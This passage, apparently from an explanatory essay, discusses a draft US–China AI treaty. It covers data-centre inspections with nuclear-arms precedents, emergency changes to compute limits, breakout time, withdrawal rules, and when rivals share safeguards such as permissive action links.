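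AI has also weakened the argument that there are few people to watch. In 2025, the drafters did not think existing models were clearly capable of speeding up AI research substantially. They warned that if such models appeared, governments would have to control their use as well as the training of new ones. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI was helping to build its successors. Inspectors would now need to know whether a data centre was answering customers or running thousands of automated researchers, which is harder than telling whether it was using models or training them. The best time to agree on this treaty may already have passed, although limits on chips would still slow automated research.

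### Letting inspectors in

Governments might reject inspections to protect military secrets, and companies might reject them to protect their methods. The drafters proposed more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. In a special inspection, both the inspected country and the country requesting it would have to approve the inspectors, who could report only information relevant to the treaty.

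Nuclear treaties have dealt with similar fears. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's former missile factories. They could weigh vehicles and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factories. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, which reduce the need for inspectors on site.

These precedents help less with China than with the United States. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts both countries, as recognised nuclear-weapon states, from the inspections it requires of other members. The United States has nevertheless let Soviet and Russian inspectors visit its missile bases, but China has never signed an agreement that lets American inspectors count its nuclear weapons. China does admit international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Data centre inspections would therefore be a larger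 change for China than for the United States.

### Limits that go out of date

A treaty with fixed numerical limits could become useless even if everyone obeyed it. The draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change a limit immediately in urgent cases. The change would last 30 days, after which the executive council would have to approve it. The LessWrong writer wanted similar flexibility, so that if someone leaked a much better algorithm, governments could withdraw the newest permitted model or reduce the number of chips a developer may hold.

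Changing the limits quickly solves the technical problem better than the political one. Each new limit would burden some countries more than others, and either the United States or China could veto an extension beyond 30 days. Governments could reduce disputes by agreeing in advance on a schedule of falling limits.

The drafters conceded that breakout time might be too short while large numbers of AI chips existed. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. The drafters accepted the greater risk of keeping the chips because they wanted people to be able to keep using AI and expected a less demanding treaty to win more support. They also admitted that a new kind of AI needing far fewer chips would undermine the plan, and that governments did not yet have the will to adopt the plan.

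The draft would also make leaving difficult. A government would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and hand over or disable its large clusters before it left. A country that had decided to race would have a strong reason to ignore that rule, but its refusal to give up the chips would be an early and clear warning.

### Sharing safeguards with a rival

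Monitoring devices would be more useful if both sides trusted them, which might require American and Chinese engineers to develop them together. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has studied the related question of when the United States helps its rivals make their nuclear weapons safer. In the early 1960s American engineers began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use. Washington wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

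Ding found that whether rivals shared a safeguard depended on how complex the technology was. A simple safeguard can spread as an idea, and American officials could tell the Soviets about the basic lock without revealing how to build a better bomb. Advanced safeguards require practical knowledge that engineers pass on by working together, which can expose details of the weapons. Rivals share that knowledge only when their experts already trust each other.

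American and Soviet scientists had some of that trust by the end of the Cold War. In 1988 they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and in the 1990s American laboratories helped Russia secure its nuclear material. The American government was less willing to help China. Contacts between American and Chinese scientists were weaker, and accusations of spying ended many of them.

For AI, the equivalent of the simple lock might be a published method for testing whether a model has a dangerous ability. A tamper-proof monitor inside a chip is more like the advanced safeguards, since each side would want to examine it for hidden functions and might learn about the other's data centres in the process. If Ding is right, engineers from both countries need to start working together well before their governments want a pause. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on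 AI Security* (2025) also uses the nuclear locks to argue for contact between experts.

The comparison is limited because a lock does not make a bomb more powerful, but a technique that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Sharing these techniques could therefore help a rival catch up. Monitoring devices are safer to share because they show how chips are being used without improving the models.

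A leading country might still give up some of its advantage in return for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. No outside authority has to enforce the pact, because both sides do better by keeping it. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A country close behind may prefer to try to win, while a leader far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries. Such a pact between the United States and China may therefore be possible only while China is behind but close enough to worry Washington.
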